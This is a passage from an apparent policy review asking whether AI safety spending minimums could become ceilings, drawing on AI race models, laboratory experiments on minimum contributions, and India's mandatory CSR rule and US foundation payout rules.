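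A developer in this model is either safe or unsafe, so it can't do more than it pledged. The model can therefore explain why developers keep or break a pledge, but it can't show whether the pledge becomes a ceiling on safety investment.

### When two firms can sustain a slower pace

Rivals may be able to enforce restraint themselves by threatening to race. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a development speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. Safety advances at a fixed speed, g, which is less than 1. Disaster can occur only while the more capable firm's capability exceeds the level of safety, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. Until a disaster, each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

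The result depends on the effective hazard, the constant disaster rate that would make racing as valuable as it is under the model's changing risks. Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5.

* If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.5, the firms can't sustain a safe pace. The growth they gain by moving ahead of safety outweighs the risk, and either firm can profit by racing.
* If it is between 0.5 and (1 − g)α, which is 1, both racing and pacing are possible. Both firms prefer to pace, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race as well.
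* If it is above 1, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium. Even a firm whose rival always races would gain by slowing down for a while to avoid the risk.

In the middle range, a threat can keep both firms at the safe pace without a regulator imposing a penalty. Each firm keeps to the safe pace as long as the other does, but if either breaks from it, both race forever after. The threat is believable because racing is the best response to a rival that will always race.

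Hidden capabilities weaken the threat. Suppose a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, after a delay of L. A firm that secretly races can build a lasting lead of L(1 − g) before its rival responds. If the discount rate is 3 and the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever capability is ahead of safety, firms in the model can sustain pacing with a delay of up to about 0.61, where one unit is the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. If the hazard is 0.6, the longest workable delay falls to about 0.09. Firms therefore need to detect cheating much sooner when the race is less dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing an outside evaluator, such as METR, inside each company could shorten the delay, because the evaluator could report on models before their release.

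This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that information about capabilities can increase danger. In their model with two teams and μ and e equal to 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if the teams learn either their own capabilities or everyone's. A team that knows it is weak takes more risk to have a chance of winning. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players also chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. But the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their safety levels only once, so they can't use what they learn to punish a rival. AI developers can revise their plans as they watch each other, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is the better guide to monitoring an agreement.

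In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety improves at the same speed whatever firms do, so they choose only how far to let capability advance, not how much to spend on safety. When they sustain pacing, they race until capability catches up with safety, then advance capability at the same speed as safety. To an outsider, this would look like bunching at a limit, but the limit is the point where danger begins, and the firms would stop there even without a published standard.

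### How much of the pressure comes from the prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how different pressures contribute to racing. The model has three developers, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three stand to gain. Each devotes 5 percent of its compute to safety and chooses how to split the rest between capability research and customers. Arriving earlier improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize.

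The main scenario starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Three racing developers make this transition in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a single rule gave all three the same research share, chosen to maximize their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6 percent. Gan takes the 18-month and 75 percent figures from a scenario by AI Futures Project, so the results show how the pressures might combine and are not forecasts.

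To compare the pressures, Gan asks how much a month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard (the monthly risk of catastrophe summed over the whole period) for a developer to accept it. A racing developer requires a reduction of about 8.3 percentage points. Of this, 0.25 points come from preferring earlier profits, 0.50 from counting only a third of the danger its speed creates, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25 points would be enough.

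The 7.5 is a remainder, though, because Gan assumes that racing developers use half their compute for capability research and then makes the contest strong enough to explain that choice. The contest's effect on risk also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after developers already count all the danger from their own research closes 39 percent. The average is 65 percent, and it falls to 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75. The contest matters in every version, but the model doesn't show that it is always the larger cause.

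Gan also raises the safety share of total compute for all three developers, which shows what an enforced spending minimum might do.

| Safety share of compute | Capability research share while racing | Catastrophe risk while racing | Catastrophe risk under a common speed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

More safety spending reduces risk, but the developers respond by racing faster, which offsets part of the benefit. In a related calculation, Gan models more productive safety research with an unchanged share of compute and finds that faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain. An auditor who checked only the safety budget would see full compliance and miss the faster racing.

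The row for 25 percent also shows a weakness in the model. In that row, developers use 75 percent of their compute for capability research and 25 percent for safety, leaving none to serve customers. They can do this because their payoffs don't include customer revenue during the race. For the same reason, a developer free to choose its own safety share would move all its customer compute into safety. Gan avoids this by fixing the share, so the model can't predict whether a developer would exceed a minimum.

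The White House accord of September 2026 sets no limit on development speed, and Gan concludes that it won't slow the race in the model. Its audits could still reduce risk by increasing safety work or making it more effective, but developers would offset some of that reduction by speeding up. A voluntary agreement on speed wouldn't hold either, because each developer would gain by breaking it. If one developer cut capability research to the level of the common rule, 0.06 percent of its compute, the other two would cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The risk of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent, and that drop is 27 percent of the one the rule achieves when it binds all three developers.

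Gan finds that when one developer slows down slightly, its rivals slow down only if the prize is large enough compared with what each developer keeps regardless of who wins. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. This qualifies the more hopeful result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that when one developer credibly commits to more safety, its rivals should follow.

### What a race implies for a safety minimum

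None of these models predicts that a minimum will make a careful developer do less safety work, but most of them couldn't produce that result. Armstrong and colleagues and Fudenberg and Koh don't include a minimum. Han and colleagues include a pledge that nobody can exceed, and Gan sets safety spending from outside the model. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider credible commitments, which rule out a shortfall by definition.

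As in the market models, developers are likely to fall short of an unenforced minimum that is higher than what they would otherwise spend on safety. If racing developers all spend exactly what an enforced minimum requires, that could be evidence that the minimum raised their spending, because competition would otherwise have kept them below it. A ceiling effect can occur only if something gives developers a reason to spend more than the minimum.

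### When competition raises safety

Competition can give developers a reason to invest in safety. Askell and colleagues note that drug companies also benefit from reaching the market quickly, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. This is probably because regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. Being first may be less of an advantage than race models assume, since later firms can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Many employees also care about how their company's products affect other people.

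*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* shows how competition for sales can lead firms that buy access to an AI model to spend more on safety than would maximize their industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take business from its rivals, and it ignores their losses when deciding how much to spend. Developers in Gan's race also ignore their rivals' losses, but there speed helps them win the prize. Whether competition helps or harms safety thus depends largely on what wins business. The supply-chain model leaves out catastrophes, though, and the AI provider in it may still invest too little in safety.

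Competition for staff could work in a similar way if good researchers prefer careful employers, as Amodei's account of hiring at Anthropic implies. Better recruits would then make up for some of the speed a developer loses to safety work. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with five teams and μ and e equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.2. Each would choose 0.4 if better recruits made up for half the lost speed, and full safety if they made up for 80 percent of it. For this to happen, recruits must know how careful each developer is, act on that knowledge, and be valuable enough to affect the race. Customers need similar information, which Askell and colleagues expect to be scarce because even experts struggle to measure the safety of complex AI systems.

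The pass-mark problem from the market models can also produce a ceiling effect in a race if recruits see only whether a team meets a published minimum. Suppose the five teams have reached a safety level of 0.4 because recruits reward every improvement. The industry then publishes a minimum of 0.3, and recruits start to treat every team that meets it as equally careful. Safety work above 0.3 now slows a team down without helping it recruit, so all five cut back to exactly 0.3. A ceiling effect is therefore most likely among developers that competition for staff or customers had already pushed above the minimum.

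## Controlled experiments on minimums, norms and racing

Market and race models mostly take motives as given, so they can't show whether a minimum changes how much people want to do. Experiments can test this by offering people the same choice with and without a minimum, which provides the comparison group missing for AI developers. But the participants are mostly students deciding about small sums.

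### Minimums that someone else imposes

Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested whether people dislike a minimum enough to give less. They paired a principal, who started with nothing, with an agent, who had 120 points. The agent could transfer any number of points, and the principal received double. The principal first chose whether to leave the agent free or require a minimum transfer, set at 5, 10 or 20 points depending on the treatment. Each agent chose a transfer for each case before learning the principal's decision. An agent who cared only about money would give nothing if free and exactly the minimum if controlled.

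| Minimum | Average transfer when free | Average transfer when controlled | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 | −12.9 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 | −5.5 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 | −1.3 |

The low minimum did the most harm because it forced so little out of the agents who would have given nothing. Suppose half the agents would freely give 0 points and half would give 40, and all of them give only the minimum when controlled. The average starts at 20 and becomes 5, 10 or 20, depending on the minimum. There is still a ceiling effect at the highest minimum, because each generous agent gives 20 points less than before, but the average stays the same because each stingy agent gives 20 points more.

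Most agents who gave less under control said they saw it as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom. Another treatment supports this explanation. When the rules of the experiment, rather than the principal, set the minimum of 10, agents gave more than they did to principals who had chosen to impose it.

Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the treatments with minimums of 5 and 10 in four samples, with 476 participants in total. Some agents again gave less when controlled, but usually not by enough to cancel what the minimum gained from the others. A principal who cares only about the average amount given could therefore impose a minimum with little risk of lowering that average. But the generous agents still gave less under a minimum, which is the result that matters for a ceiling effect.

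An AI developer that publishes its own minimum has no one else to resent for imposing it. An accord that binds every signatory equally also implies less distrust of any one of them, and in experiments with informal agreements, the negative effect of imposing a minimum disappeared when it bound both parties. Resentment is more likely when a regulator or a large customer singles out one company. If voluntary minimums become ceilings, the cause is probably something other than resentment, such as a change in what people regard as enough.

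### Compulsory contributions to a shared fund

In a public-goods game, each member of a group decides how much to put into a fund that benefits everyone. Safety research is partly a public good, because a developer's rivals can use its published findings and would also suffer from a disaster it failed to prevent. Many public-goods experiments include a compulsory minimum contribution.

Economists who run these experiments use "crowding out" for the share of a compulsory contribution that people take back by giving less voluntarily. *Displacement* is a clearer name because the effect can happen without any change in motives. If someone who would have given five tokens is required to give two and chooses to give three more, they have displaced the whole compulsory part but still give five. Likewise, a developer that spends 15 percent on safety before and after an 8 percent minimum becomes law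 has displaced all 8 points, but the minimum hasn't become a ceiling.

Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, put 108 economics students into groups of three and gave each student seven tokens a round. If all three contributed three tokens, each earned 61 cents, and no student could earn more by being the only one to change. If all three contributed six, each earned 109 cents. Some students had to contribute at least two tokens, while others had no minimum. Since two is less than three, the minimum shouldn't affect a group of players who care only about their own earnings.

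Over 20 rounds, students without the minimum contributed 2.78 tokens on average, and students with it contributed 3.35, including the compulsory two. Without displacement, the second average would have been 4.78, so displacement was 71.5 percent. The way contributions were spread makes this weaker evidence of a ceiling effect than it would otherwise be.

Without the minimum, 40 percent of contributions were two tokens or fewer, while with it, 37 percent were exactly two. Contributions of four or more rose from 26 to 39 percent of the total. If the minimum had only raised every zero and one to two, the average would have been about 3.03, so the rest of the increase came from people giving more than the minimum required. Andreoni suggests that people may enjoy giving but dislike being taken advantage of, and a minimum limits how far others can exploit them. A careful AI developer might do more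 on safety if it knew its rivals couldn't drop below a certain level.

Other researchers have found less of this extra generosity. *An Experimental Test of the Public Goods Crowding Out Hypothesis*, by Sutter and Weck-Hannemann, repeated Andreoni's conditions and found almost complete displacement. *Crowding Out Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods* tested two levels of compulsory contribution and mixed the groups after every round. It couldn't rule out complete displacement in two of three comparisons, and the exception was the one closest to Andreoni's design. Under complete displacement, average total contributions stay the same, much as the simplest market model predicts for a minimum below the private optimum.

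### When a low minimum pulls people down

Those experiments compare different people with and without a minimum, so they can't show how any one person responded. Kocher, Martinsson and colleagues (2016) had the same people decide under both conditions in *Is there a hidden cost of imposing a minimum contribution level*. They put 144 participants at Renmin University in Beijing into groups of four and gave each person 20 tokens. Each contributed token paid 0.6 to every group member, so it earned the group 2.4 but cost the contributor 0.4. Each participant made one decision without a minimum and one with a minimum, which was 2 tokens for half of them and 7 for the other half.

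In a follow-up with 96 participants, each person said whether they wanted the minimum, and one randomly selected member's choice applied to the whole group.

| Minimum | Who decided | Those already above it, without minimum | The same people, with minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Experimenter | 10.76 | 9.10 |
| 7 | Experimenter | 12.40 | 12.00 |
| 2 | Group member | 9.59 | 9.13 |
| 7 | Group member | 11.89 | 13.16 |

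Only the drop from 10.76 to 9.10 is statistically significant. It looks like a ceiling effect of about 15 percent among people who already met the minimum. Just 11 percent of participants moved from above the minimum of 2 to exactly 2. Most of the reductions ended well above 2, so a search for bunching at the minimum would have missed them.

Kocher and colleagues suggest that people may treat a minimum as a reference point. A minimum of 2 is far below what most people gave, so it may have made a contribution of 10 look excessive. A minimum of 7 was close to the average and did not have this effect. Participants also stated how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three members. Under the imposed minimum of 2, these stated contributions rose less as the others' average increased.

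Part of the drop would probably have happened anyway. People who give an unusually large amount once tend to give less the next time, and people who give very little tend to give more. Sorting participants by what they gave without a minimum therefore makes the generous group appear to cut back. The same effect may explain why participants who had given 2 or less contributed 4.50 on average under the imposed minimum of 2.

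Averages across everyone avoid this problem because upward and downward drift cancel out. The third column below shows what the average would have been if everybody under the minimum had moved up exactly to it and nobody else had changed.

| Minimum | Who decided | Expected average | Actual average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Experimenter | 8.08 | 7.69 | −0.39 |
| 7 | Experimenter | 10.15 | 10.92 | +0.77 |
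| 2 | Group member | 7.06 | 6.83 | −0.23 |
| 7 | Group member | 8.94 | 10.17 | +1.23 |

By this measure, the imposed minimum of 2 reduced contributions by about 0.4 tokens per person. If the entire reduction came from people who would have given more than 2, they cut back by about 0.6 tokens each, roughly a third of the drop in the first table. Contributions had a standard deviation of about 6 across people, so chance could explain a reduction this small. In both experiments, however, contributions were lower than expected under a minimum of 2 and higher under a minimum of 7.

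This gives some reason to avoid very low safety minimums. AI Futures Project suggests an opening minimum of 5 percent of compute. That would be like the minimum of 2 if most leading developers already spend much more than 5 percent, and like the minimum of 7 if they spend about 5 percent or less.

The follow-up also shows that people who choose a minimum can differ a lot from those who don't, which is one of the obstacles to comparing AI developers. Two-thirds of the people offered a minimum of 2 wanted it. Without any minimum, those who wanted it gave 7.78 tokens on average, while those who didn't gave 4.19.

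Other public-goods experiments are more favorable to minimums. *Public Goods and Minimum Provision Levels* finds that a binding minimum makes free riders contribute more without reducing other people's voluntary contributions, whether an authority imposes the minimum or the group votes for it. *Mandatory minimum contributions, heterogeneous endowments and voluntary public-good provision* studies groups whose members have different amounts of money and compares three kinds of minimum: the same sum for everyone, the same share, and a share that rises with wealth. The minimums served as norms and could raise average contributions, especially when richer members had to give a larger share. AI developers also differ greatly in size, but proposed safety minimums generally set the same percentage for all of them.

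### What people come to expect

A minimum can also change what people demand from each other. Falk, Fehr and Zehnder (2006), in *Fairness Perceptions and Reservation Wages*, set up a laboratory labor market in which participants acted as firms or workers. They recorded the lowest wage each worker would accept (the reservation wage) before, during and after a temporary minimum wage.

The minimum wage raised workers' reservation wages, which stayed higher after the researchers removed the minimum. Firms then had to pay more than they had before it was introduced. Falk and colleagues explain this through fairness. A wage that once seemed decent looks less generous when it is the legal minimum, so some workers demand more and firms pay above the minimum to hire them.

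Something similar could happen if AI researchers choose their employers partly on safety. Once a pledge makes 8 percent the least a respectable developer spends, recruits may expect 12 percent from a company that claims to care about safety, and they might still expect it after the pledge ends. This would affect spending only if recruits turned down jobs over it, as the workers in the experiment could turn down a wage. People who might be harmed by a dangerous model have no comparable way to refuse.

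Minimum wages don't always have this effect in the laboratory, either. Kocher and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Wang in which a low minimum wage strongly reduced the wages firms offered. A reference point can make workers ask for more or make employers comfortable offering less, and the outcome depends partly on which side has more power to hold out.

The best-known evidence that people can do less after learning they are doing better than others comes from household electricity use. Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007), in *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, left notices at 290 homes in San Marcos, California, telling each household how its electricity use compared with the neighborhood average. Over the following weeks, households that had used more than average cut their use by 1.22 kilowatt-hours a day, while those that had used less increased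 theirs by 0.89.

Some notices, chosen at random, also had a hand-drawn face, smiling for homes below the average and frowning for homes above it. Among low users who received the smile, consumption rose by only 0.24 kilowatt-hours, not statistically distinguishable from zero. Low users might have drifted back toward the average without any notice, but that drift should have been about the same with and without the smile. The difference between 0.89 and 0.24 is therefore better evidence than the rise of 0.89 alone.

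A safety minimum differs from a neighborhood average, but a careful developer would often learn from its announcement that rivals do less than it thought, and a published table of safety shares would show this directly. A developer could be more tempted to relax its efforts than a household was, because relaxing saves the developer money but raised the household's electricity bill. The smile suggests that regulators and journalists who publish such a table should give visible credit to firms above the minimum. But a drawn face probably won't offset the savings from cutting a large safety budget, so the credit would have to bring in customers or staff, as a higher grade does in the pass-mark model.

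### Racing against another player

The public-goods games have no winner, so they can't show how people behave when choosing safety means losing a lead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tests this with pairs of people recruited online, with each person playing a company developing a technology. Its main analysis covers 338 participants. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. They could see each other's earlier choices and positions.

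| Player's choice | Pay if rival is safe | Pay if rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one, which makes nine rounds on average. The leader won a prize of 100, or the players split it if they tied. Anyone who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. For example, a player with a 60 percent maximum who chose unsafe development in half the rounds faced a 30 percent chance of a setback.

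The researchers preregistered a prediction that people would choose unsafe development less often under a 90 percent maximum than under a 60 percent maximum. They found no difference, and a separate test of each participant's willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. They added the 10 percent treatment later, and unsafe choices were common in all three treatments.

The payoffs may partly explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. If both players are safe for nine rounds, each receives 59. If one player makes a single unsafe choice and the other doesn't respond, the first takes the whole prize and can expect about 109, 103 or 99, depending on the maximum risk. Even when the maximum is 90 percent, one unsafe choice in nine adds only 10 percentage points of risk. A rule that punishes habitual risk-taking may therefore do little to stop someone from taking one small risk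 to get ahead.

The other findings come from exploratory analysis, which the researchers planned after seeing that their predictions had failed. The clearest pattern was imitation. For a player who was level with the rival and had just chosen safe development, the odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen it.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just been safe, each step behind was associated with about a third higher odds of an unsafe choice. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out how each player began the race. When a player had just been unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated relationship reversed, with unsafe choices more likely the further ahead the player was. According to the paper, these estimates don't isolate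 cause and effect, because both players' earlier choices determine who is behind.

If developers mainly imitate each other, a minimum that stops one from cutting corners could also help restrain its rival, and a publicly broken commitment could encourage the rival to cut corners too. The experiment didn't test either possibility, because it had no minimum and offered only two levels of safety. A setback in the experiment also hurt only the player who had it, whereas an AI catastrophe could harm rivals and the public.

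*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) ran the same race with language models as players and extended it to groups of up to five. Before interpreting the choices of seven models, the researchers used 41 questions to check whether a model could recall the rules, track the race and calculate payoffs. Models that recalled the rules well sometimes failed at the other two tasks. Relabelling the two actions could change a model's later choices even though the game was the same.

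Models with similar overall rates of unsafe choices also responded differently to their rivals and to their position in the race. In races with three to five players, unsafe choices didn't rise or fall consistently with the number of competitors. These results are useful mainly as a warning to anyone who wants to simulate an AI race with language models. They provide little evidence about how the companies that build the models would behave.

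### From student volunteers to AI developers

Participants in Kocher and colleagues' first experiment earned about 44 yuan on average, when a student lunch cost 10 yuan. An AI developer sets its safety budget with far more money at stake, and executives, investors and staff all have a say. The pleasure of giving and the resentment of control may matter less there. Reference points might matter as much or more, since finance departments routinely compare budgets with those of other firms.

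In the experiments on minimums, the software also rejected any contribution below the minimum, even when group members had chosen that minimum themselves. The results therefore apply better to an enforced law than to a voluntary pledge. They can't show how often people break a minimum they set for themselves, or what happens to a careful participant who sees a rival break one.

An experiment could fill this gap by having players race under a safety minimum that they are able to break. Each round, each player would divide a budget between speed and safety in any proportion. A first race without a minimum would show how much each player chooses to spend on safety. The researchers would then randomly assign players to a second race under one of four rules: no minimum, a minimum that each player announces, one that the players agree on together, or one that the experimenter enforces. The prize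 would be large in some races and small in others. In some races, players would see exactly how much their rival spent on safety, and in others they would see only whether the rival had met its minimum.

The group that races twice without a minimum is needed to show how much the most careful players would have reduced their safety spending anyway. A ceiling effect would appear as a larger drop among careful players in the other groups. If safety spending varied as much as contributions did in Kocher and colleagues' game, detecting a difference of one token in 20 would take about 560 careful players under each rule, and more if the choices of paired players are closely linked. Running this online would be feasible but expensive. A smaller version could use teams of experienced managers who have to defend their safety budget to a board, to test whether an organization treats a minimum differently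 from a student playing alone.

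## Spending minimums and voluntary programmes outside AI

Company boards, charitable foundations and governments have set budgets knowing that a published minimum existed. The minimums were not randomly assigned, so each case needs an estimate of what the organisation would have spent without one. The closest test of a ceiling effect comes from India, where a 2013 law set a minimum for larger companies of 2 percent of profit spent on social causes, and a few of those companies were already spending more.

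### India's 2 percent rule

In 2009 India's government issued voluntary guidelines urging companies to spend on education, health, the environment and other social causes (corporate social responsibility, or CSR). The guidelines seem to have had little effect. From April 2014, Section 135 of the Companies Act 2013 required a company to spend at least 2 percent of its average profit over the previous three years on CSR if it met any one of three thresholds: net worth of 5 billion rupees, sales of 10 billion, or net profit of 50 million (about $770,000 at the time). The profit threshold covered the most firms, since roughly half of India's listed companies earned that much.

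At first, a company that spent less than 2 percent could still comply by publishing its reasons, an arrangement called "comply or explain". A company that neither spent the 2 percent nor explained why risked a fine of 10,000 rupees plus 1,000 rupees a day, which is trivial for a large company. The law was firmer about procedure and required every covered company to have a board committee write a CSR policy and monitor it.

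*The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, working paper 2016, journal article 2018) compares CSR spending just before and just after the rule took effect. Before the rule, most Indian companies did not have to disclose this spending, but the securities regulator required the 100 largest listed firms to do so. Dharmapala and Khanna collected those firms' reports by hand and found 55 that made a profit and gave complete figures in both years.

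| CSR spending before the rule | Firms | Average share of profit, 2014 | Average share of profit, 2015 | Total, 2014 (billion rupees) | Total, 2015 (billion rupees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 percent | 45 | 0.8% | 1.5% | 14.1 | 22.6 |
| 2 percent or more | 10 | 2.7% | 2.2% | 16.4 | 13.0 |

The ten high spenders cut back toward the minimum, as the ceiling hypothesis predicts. They had accounted for more than half of the spending in the sample, so their cuts offset about 40 percent of the increase from the other 45 firms. Total spending still rose by 16 percent.

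The distribution of spending also changed. Firms were widely spread in 2014, but in 2015 a large group was at 2 percent, and firms seem to have moved there from both above and below. A ceiling effect should produce this bunching, which appeared even though firms below 2 percent could have stayed there and explained why.

However, ten firms is a very small number. After Dharmapala and Khanna adjust for changes in profit, the average cut among high spenders is 0.38 percentage points, but this estimate is based on eight firms and is only weakly statistically significant. The sample also has no comparison group, because the rule covered all the largest companies.

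The main rival explanation is that unusually high spenders tend to drift back toward the average, as generous participants do in laboratory games. Dharmapala and Khanna tested this with the 45 firms below 2 percent. The typical firm in the sample spent about 1 percent, so if drift were the only cause, firms between 1 and 2 percent should have cut back. Instead they raised their spending by about 0.4 points. This rules out drift as the only cause, but it is weaker evidence about the ten high spenders. The rule pressed firms at 1.5 percent to spend more, which could have hidden a downward drift among them, but it put no such pressure on a firm at 3 percent. The cluster at exactly 2 percent is better evidence, because drift alone would not bring firms to that number.

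Some of the cut may also have come from firms no longer counting items that the new rules excluded, such as activities in the normal course of business, benefits for their own employees and anything done abroad. The families that control many Indian companies could also have moved their giving from the company to their own charities. Dharmapala and Khanna could not link company spending to those families' personal giving.

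#### A comparison with firms outside the rule

Rajgopal and Tantri (2023), in *Does a Government Mandate Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility?*, supply the missing comparison group, high spenders that were too small for the rule to cover. They compared these firms with high spenders that the rule did cover, following both groups for about five years before the rule and about five years after it.

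Tantri (2023), in *How a Mandate Shrunk India Inc's Voluntary Philanthropy*, reports that average spending fell by two-thirds, from 10.8 percent of profit to about 3.6 percent, among firms that had spent more than 2 percent. Among firms that had spent less than 2 percent, it rose from 0.7 to 2.2 percent. An average as high as 10.8 percent probably includes firms with very small profits in some years, since a modest donation can be a large share of a tiny profit.

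But high spenders outside the rule also cut back sharply. Relative to them, the covered firms reduced spending by about 30 percent of its earlier level in rupees, or 33 percent when spending is measured against assets. The units differ, so the figures can't be compared exactly, but a good part of the two-thirds drop would apparently have happened without the rule. About a third is a better estimate of the ceiling effect than the 67 percent decline reported in an early version of the research, which Columbia Business School publicized.

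Even that figure depends on why the uncovered firms cut back. If their spending was returning to normal after unusually generous years, subtracting their decline is correct. But if they had started to regard 2 percent as enough, the rule affected them too, and the comparison understates its effect.

Accounts of the study also differ on total spending. Columbia Business School's *What Happens When CSR Is Mandated?* (2022) says that the total fell, while Tantri, who co-wrote the study, reports that it rose by 82 percent as new firms started to spend. The increase is more plausible because it fits the pattern among the large firms that Dharmapala and Khanna studied, and because the 33 percent decline that Columbia Business School cites covers only the firms that had been high spenders.

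#### Why generous firms cut back

In Dharmapala and Khanna's model, as in the simplest market model, a minimum doesn't affect a firm that already exceeds it. They therefore suggest that the rule changed what extra spending could achieve. Suppose good companies once set themselves apart by spending 4 percent while others spent nothing. After the rule, the others spend 2 percent, and a good company might need to spend 8 percent to stand out as clearly. If that costs too much, it spends 2 percent like the others. Companies may also have treated 2 percent as a focal point, or the rule may have weakened managers' own wish to give.

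Advertising data favor the first explanation. Tantri reports that the high spenders raised their advertising by about 25 percent after the rule, roughly the amount they had cut from CSR. These firms also wrote less about their social spending. In a much larger sample, however, Dharmapala and Khanna found that covered firms became slightly less likely to advertise at all as CSR spending spread. If both findings are right, companies used social spending partly to win goodwill, and those that had relied on it bought advertisements instead once the rule made it less distinctive.

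The goodwill from social spending was worth little to most companies. When the government first announced the plan in 2010, share prices of firms just above the profit threshold fell by about 3 percent relative to firms just below it, although this estimate is only marginally significant. *Does Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR) Create Shareholder Value?* (Manchiraju and Rajgopal, 2017) estimates that the law lowered affected firms' share prices by 4.1 percent on average. If the spending had paid for itself, investors would have had no reason to mark these companies down.

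The rule may also have weakened competition among generous firms. Bansal, Khanna and Sydlowski (2021), in *Incentives for corporate social responsibility in India*, studied 39,736 firms and found that peer pressure had encouraged CSR spending, but that its influence diminished once the law set a norm. They interpret this as crowding out. A simpler possible explanation is that firms have less reason to consider what their peers spend when the law sets an amount for everyone. Either way, a "race to the top" among AI developers could slow down if they agreed on what counts as enough.

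Some measured declines don't look like the effect of a ceiling. In another study, described by the Rotman School of Management, average spending by firms that spent voluntarily fell from 1.85 percent of their three-year earnings to 1.5 percent. That average started below the 2 percent minimum and moved further from it, so a pull toward the minimum can't be the whole explanation. Some of these firms may have decided that they could publish an excuse instead of meeting the minimum.

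#### From explanations to penalties

Many firms spent less than 2 percent. Among 53 of the largest companies, about a third spent 2 percent or more in the first year, and nearly all the others gave reasons for falling short. Common reasons were that the rule was new and that worthy causes were hard to find in time. Dharmapala and Khanna found few of the reasons compelling. After two years, 37 of the 100 largest companies still spent less than 2 percent, according to Columbia Business School. Bansal and colleagues found that firms of all sizes covered by the rule spent an average of 1 percent.

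The government responded by tightening the rule. In July 2019 the finance minister announced that noncompliance would become a criminal offense, then reversed the decision within weeks. A 2020 amendment set financial penalties instead. According to the law firm Fox Mandal, a company that fails to transfer its unspent money as the law requires owes a penalty of twice that amount or 10 million rupees, whichever is less. A company that withholds 100 million rupees therefore owes a penalty of 10 million, a tenth of what it kept. Spending became compulsory in January 2021, replacing the earlier comply-or-explain rule, according to Conventus Law (2021).

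The new rules also affected companies that spent more than the minimum. Ropes & Gray's *India Substantially Revamps CSR Requirements* (2021) describes a provision that lets a company count any excess against its requirement for the next three years. A company that owes 10 million rupees a year and spends 13 million can spend 7 million the following year and still comply. This removes one reason to avoid exceeding the minimum in a good year, but it also makes the excess a prepayment, so a company that uses the full credit spends only the minimum on average.

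The definition of social spending has also needed repeated work. Legal 500's *Proposed Amendments To The CSR Framework* (2026) summarizes draft changes from November 2026 that would expressly exclude one-off events, money for government programs, and gifts of a company's own products other than for disaster relief. Most of these exclusions were already in official guidance.

A better test of the rule may be coming. Mondaq's *The Corporate Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026* explains that a bill from March 2026 would double the profit threshold to 100 million rupees. A parliamentary committee backed that figure in August. If the bill becomes law, the rule will no longer cover many companies with profits between 50 and 100 million rupees, but it will still cover slightly larger ones. A fall in spending among the newly exempt companies would suggest that the minimum had raised their spending. If those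 that once spent more than 2 percent did so again, that would suggest the minimum had lowered theirs.

### The 5 percent payout of US foundations

A private foundation is a charitable fund that usually gets its money from one family or company and invests it. The Tax Reform Act of 1969 introduced a minimum payout, partly because some foundations had enjoyed tax advantages for years while giving little away. Foundations must now pay out about 5 percent of their investment assets each year. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Private Foundations and the 5 Percent Payout Rule* (2023), which argues against a higher requirement, describes the figure as a compromise between giving now and being able to give later. A foundation that pays out too little owes a 30 percent tax on the shortfall, so this minimum is much stricter than India's original rule.

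*Foundation giving is up—but what about the payout rate?* (Sato, 2026) reports payout rates for 288 independent foundations that answered a survey by Candid, a nonprofit that collects data on charities.

| Payout rate, fiscal 2025 | Foundations |
|---|---|
| Below 4.5% | 17 |
| 4.5–4.9% | 13 |
| 5.0–5.4% | 142 |
| 5.5–5.9% | 17 |
| 6.0–7.9% | 54 |
| 8.0% or more | 45 |

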